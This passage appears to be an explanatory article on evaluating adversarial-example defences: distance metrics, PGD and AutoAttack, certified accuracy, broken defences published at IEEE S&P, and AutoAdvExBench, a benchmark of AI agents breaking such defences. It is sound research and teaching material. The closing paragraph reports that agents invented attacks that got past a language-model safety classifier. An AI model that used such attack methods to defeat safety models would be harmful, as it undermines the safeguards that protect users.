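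ABS was by far the best of these networks under L2, but it was only 8% accurate at an L∞ distance of 0.3. Its binary version did well under L∞ and L0 but lost most of the L2 gain. The search inside ABS obscures its gradients, so the attacks had to estimate them numerically. Schott's group acknowledged that this might favour ABS and added an attack that exploits the generators. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

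### Does stopping the L2 attack stop the others?

Carlini and Wagner expected in 2016 that a defence that stopped their L2 attack would also stop their L0 and L∞ attacks. The adversarially trained network is a clear counterexample if "stop" means forcing the attacker to make larger changes. In Rony and colleagues' tests, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed changes about 50% larger on that network than on an ordinary one, but an attacker had to change only four pixels, compared with nine on the ordinary network.

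ABS is a weaker counterexample because some of its robustness to L2 changes carried over to L∞ changes. It resisted L2 changes far better at the usual perturbation limits, but its median L∞ distance was almost three times that of the undefended network.

Robustness under one distance metric guarantees very little robustness under another. A network that resists every change with an L2 distance of up to 1.5 must also resist any change to two pixels, since √2 is less than 1.5, but it may fail when three pixels change. Under L∞, it is guaranteed to resist only changes of up to 1.5/28, or about 0.054, which is far below the usual limit of 0.3.

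Carlini and Wagner's expectation is more reasonable if "stop" means that the L2 attack finds nothing at any distance. Their L0 attack starts by running the L2 attack, so it would fail too. But a complete failure would more likely indicate masked gradients than a robust network.

### What a mean distance hides

A minimal-distortion attack produces a distance for each image, and a fixed-budget attack produces only a success or a failure. Five invented images show how the two kinds of result are related. Suppose these are the true smallest L∞ distances for two networks:

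| Image | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Mean | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Network A misclassifies the first image without any attack, so its distance is 0. The robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of images whose smallest distance is greater than that budget:

| Budget | Network A | Network B |
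|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.35 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% |

Networks A and B have the same mean distance, but they differ in robustness at a given budget, the amount by which an attacker can change each pixel. A budget of 0.1 is enough to fool A on two images in five but never B, while a budget of 0.3 is always enough to fool B. The mean distance equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget, and curves with very different shapes can have the same area. For A, the area is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.27 + 0.4 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.21.

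A mean can also mislead when an attack fails on some images. If the attack found no adversarial example for A's fifth image and the tester averaged only the successes, the mean would drop to about 0.17. The network would seem less robust because one image was too hard to attack. The median would stay at 0.31 if the tester counted the failure as infinite distortion.

Accuracy at a single budget has the opposite fault, because it omits accuracy at every other budget. Network A's accuracy is 60% at 0.3 and 20% at 0.35. The same thing happened with real networks in Schott and colleagues' comparison. At 0.3, the budget used in its training, the adversarially trained network had 88% accuracy and binary ABS had 77%, but at 0.35 binary ABS was well ahead. Reporting the whole curve of accuracy against budget avoids both problems, and a minimal-distortion attack provides it in one run.

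### Why PGD and combined attacks became standard

PGD's main advantage is its simplicity. Forty steps take little enough compute to repeat for every batch of training images, which would be infeasible with Carlini and Wagner's full search. PGD also tests how many images an attacker can still get misclassified within a defence's stated budget.

Mądry and colleagues argued that projected gradient descent (PGD) was about as strong as a gradient attack could be. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses for each image were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would find much better perturbations, so a network that resisted PGD would resist all such attacks.

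The evidence supports the conjecture better for L∞ than for L2. Even for L∞, running the attack from 20 starting points instead of one lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. For L2, results from PGD had suggested a median distance above 5 on the adversarially trained network, but Brendel and colleagues later found a median of 1.15 with an attack that also uses gradients.

Different attacks also fail on different networks. DeepFool found a median L2 distance of 9.0 against the adversarially trained network, while the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's labels, found 1.4. Against binary ABS, a version of DeepFool that estimates gradients found 1.4 and the Boundary Attack found 6.0. A tester who used only one of these attacks would have greatly overrated one of the two networks. Testers can guard against this by running several attacks and keeping the best result for each image. AutoAttack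 made this routine by running a fixed set of attacks automatically.

### Certified accuracy

Even when every attack tried on an image fails, a better one might succeed. Certified accuracy counts only the images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within the budget alters the label. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under AutoAttack can never be lower than certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between the two.

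The simplest proofs track ranges of values. On the two-pixel classifier with an L∞ budget of 0.1, the first pixel lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and the second between 0.6 and 0.8. The lead is therefore at least 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.6 − 2.6 = 1.3, so no allowed change can alter the label. In a deep network, the ranges widen from layer to layer because the calculation ignores which values can occur together, and the final range is often too wide to prove anything. Interval bound propagation (IBP) trains the network to keep these ranges narrow. Other methods do the same with more precise bounds.

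*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) compares four MNIST networks trained with such methods, using 300 test images and a perturbation budget of 0.2. The budget is presumably measured in L∞ distance, since these training methods are usually used for that distance.

| Training method | No attack | Proved by an established verifier | Proved by the new verifier | Under PGD |
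|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 99.00% | 81.67% | 83.33% | 86.00% |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.67% | 87.33% | 88.33% | 90.00% |
| DeepPoly | 98.00% | 86.67% | 88.00% | 90.33% |
| Dual-WK | 82.00% | 61.00% | 61.67% | 62.67% |

With the new verifier, the proofs and the attack settle all but three to eight of the 300 images for each network. The small sample is a larger source of uncertainty, because a result of 88% on 300 images could easily be three or four points off for the full test set. These networks are also not the best available. The network by Zhang and colleagues had already reached a certified accuracy of at least 87% at twice this budget, though at a budget of 0.4 it also kept the old label for many images that people read as a new digit.

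A low certified accuracy may be due to the verifier instead of the network. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) applied a verifier based on linear programming to two MNIST networks of the same design at an L∞ budget of 0.1. Certified accuracy was 88% for the network whose training suited this verifier and 42% for the other. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in robustness, but the verifier had an obvious advantage on the first network.

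Higher percentages are often for much smaller perturbations. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) gives 95.7% as the best certified accuracy on MNIST at a distance of 0.3, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports about 95% at the same distance for a network that is 98.4% accurate without an attack. Both use an idea that Szegedy and colleagues sketched in 2013, which is to calculate a limit on how much the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. Training now keeps that limit small enough to be useful.

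The distance in these two papers is almost certainly L2, the usual choice for such proofs. An L2 distance of 0.3 is a root-mean-square change of less than three grey levels per pixel. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average L2 distance of 1.36 to fool an undefended network, so that network probably resists most changes of 0.3 too, although nobody has proved it. An L∞ budget of 0.3 allows L2 distances of up to 8.4, so the L2 and L∞ results are very different achievements even though both use the figure 0.3.

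### Checks that need no code

Some combinations of reported numbers cannot occur if the tester has found the worst case. A reader can look for these violations:

- Accuracy under attack is higher than accuracy without one. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged.
- Accuracy rises as the budget grows. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows.
- A combination of attacks leaves a higher accuracy than one of its members, or extra restarts raise it.
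- Certified accuracy exceeds accuracy under attack for the same images and budget.
- Results for different distances conflict. If changing k pixels fools a network on half the images, its accuracy at an L2 distance of √k can't be above 50%.
- A classifier with ten classes is much more than 10% accurate at an L∞ distance of 0.5.

No training method can make an MNIST classifier more than about 11% accurate on the test set if an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.5. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so every pixel is within 0.5 of mid-grey, and the attacker can turn every test image into the same solid grey square. The classifier has to give that square one label, which is right only for the images that originally showed that digit. If the ten digits were equally common, that would be 10% of the images. The most common digit in the test set, 1, makes up a little over 11%, so that is the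 highest possible accuracy.

The argument holds only if the defence must label every image, since a detector could reject the grey square. It also does not directly apply to the usual budget of 0.3, which is too small to make training images of different digits identical. At a budget of 1, however, the attacker can replace any digit with any other, so the accuracy of every classifier that uses more than one label must fall to zero.

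In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used the grey image to question an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a distance of 0.7. Papers with the same fault continued to appear.

### Two papers at IEEE S&P

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) published both defensive distillation and Carlini and Wagner's attacks on it. In 2023 and 2024, it accepted two more defences whose published figures failed these checks. Carlini (2024) argued in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that reviewers could have rejected both from the figures alone.

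The 2023 paper on the AI-Guardian defence reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5. Since pixels run from 0 to 1, raising the limit above 1 doesn't help an attacker, and at 1 the attack should always succeed. The paper also claimed resistance to an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of the image, which contains almost every MNIST digit in full. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) broke the defence completely and found it no more robust than an undefended network.

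The 2024 defence, Sabre by Alec Diallo and Paul Patras, filters noise out of an image before classifying it. Its paper reported an accuracy of more than 60% on MNIST at an L∞ distance of 0.5, about six times the maximum possible at that distance. In another experiment, Sabre was 83% accurate without an attack and 94% accurate under one. Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre is more accurate under attack because it removes noise from its inputs. Carlini answered that, in that case, leaving the images unchanged would be a stronger attack than any they had tried.

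*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini's paper on the attack, traces the cause to a mistake in one line of the evaluation code. The line applied BPDA, which substitutes an approximate gradient for a missing one, where it should not have been used. Removing that line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

Diallo and Patras said that their first code release had been incomplete and published a new version, which included a pixel-rounding component that their paper had not described. According to the formula that Carlini reprints, a setting of 0.3 would round each pixel to 0 or 1, much like the black-and-white conversion in Schott's comparison. This time the evaluation did not use BPDA, which was needed to get past the rounding, and changing one line broke the defence again.

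The two sides also disagreed about whether the paper should have mentioned the rounding. Diallo and Patras said that it was not fundamental to the method and that they had left it out for lack of space. Carlini objected that if the rounding was unnecessary, the defence should have survived the first attack without it, and if it was necessary, the paper should have described it. The objection is persuasive because readers could not have reproduced the defence from the paper.

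After the second break, Diallo and Patras said that the fix needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini spent six weeks asking for the details, appealed to the conference's chairs, and then published the criticism in early May 2024. The new code arrived later that month with about 300 lines of changes, and Carlini broke it by disabling one line.

### Whether AI agents can do the testing

GPT-4 wrote all the code for Carlini's attack on AI-Guardian, sometimes from vague instructions and faster than Carlini could have. But Carlini had decided what to attack and how, so the experiment did not show that a language model could evaluate a defence on its own.

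In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents can break published defences against adversarial examples. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and got 51 implementations from 46 papers to run. They also included 24 simplified versions of published defences, taken from a self-study course. The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within an L∞ distance of the originals of 0.3 for MNIST, or 8 grey levels for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half of what it was without an attack. The test is unusually clear because a program can check the images without judging how the agent made them.

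General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then built an agent that works through four stages, much as a person would: run the defence, make it differentiable, try one gradient step, and extend this to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of the study, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11.

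Many failures came from handling old research code. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version lacks. Other failures came from gradient masking. One agent wrote a substitute gradient for a step that had none, but it returned only the sum of the input pixels and so gave the attack no useful direction. When a masked gradient made PGD fail, the model never identified the right fix.

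Later models did better. In the conference version, from July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report these shares of defences broken:

| Agent | Real defences | Simplified defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the simplified defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real ones. Tests on simplified code alone would not have shown most of that improvement. The percentages don't measure the share of defences that are insecure. The researchers may have run some defences with poor settings, so breaking one of these copies doesn't refute the original. An agent's failure to break a defence is also no evidence that it is robust.

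These results are now well over a year old, and no one seems to have published scores on this benchmark for the models of late 2026. Work on a related problem suggests those scores would be much higher. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help invented new gradient-based attacks on language models. Their attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time against one safety model, while none of the more than 30 existing methods exceeded 50%.
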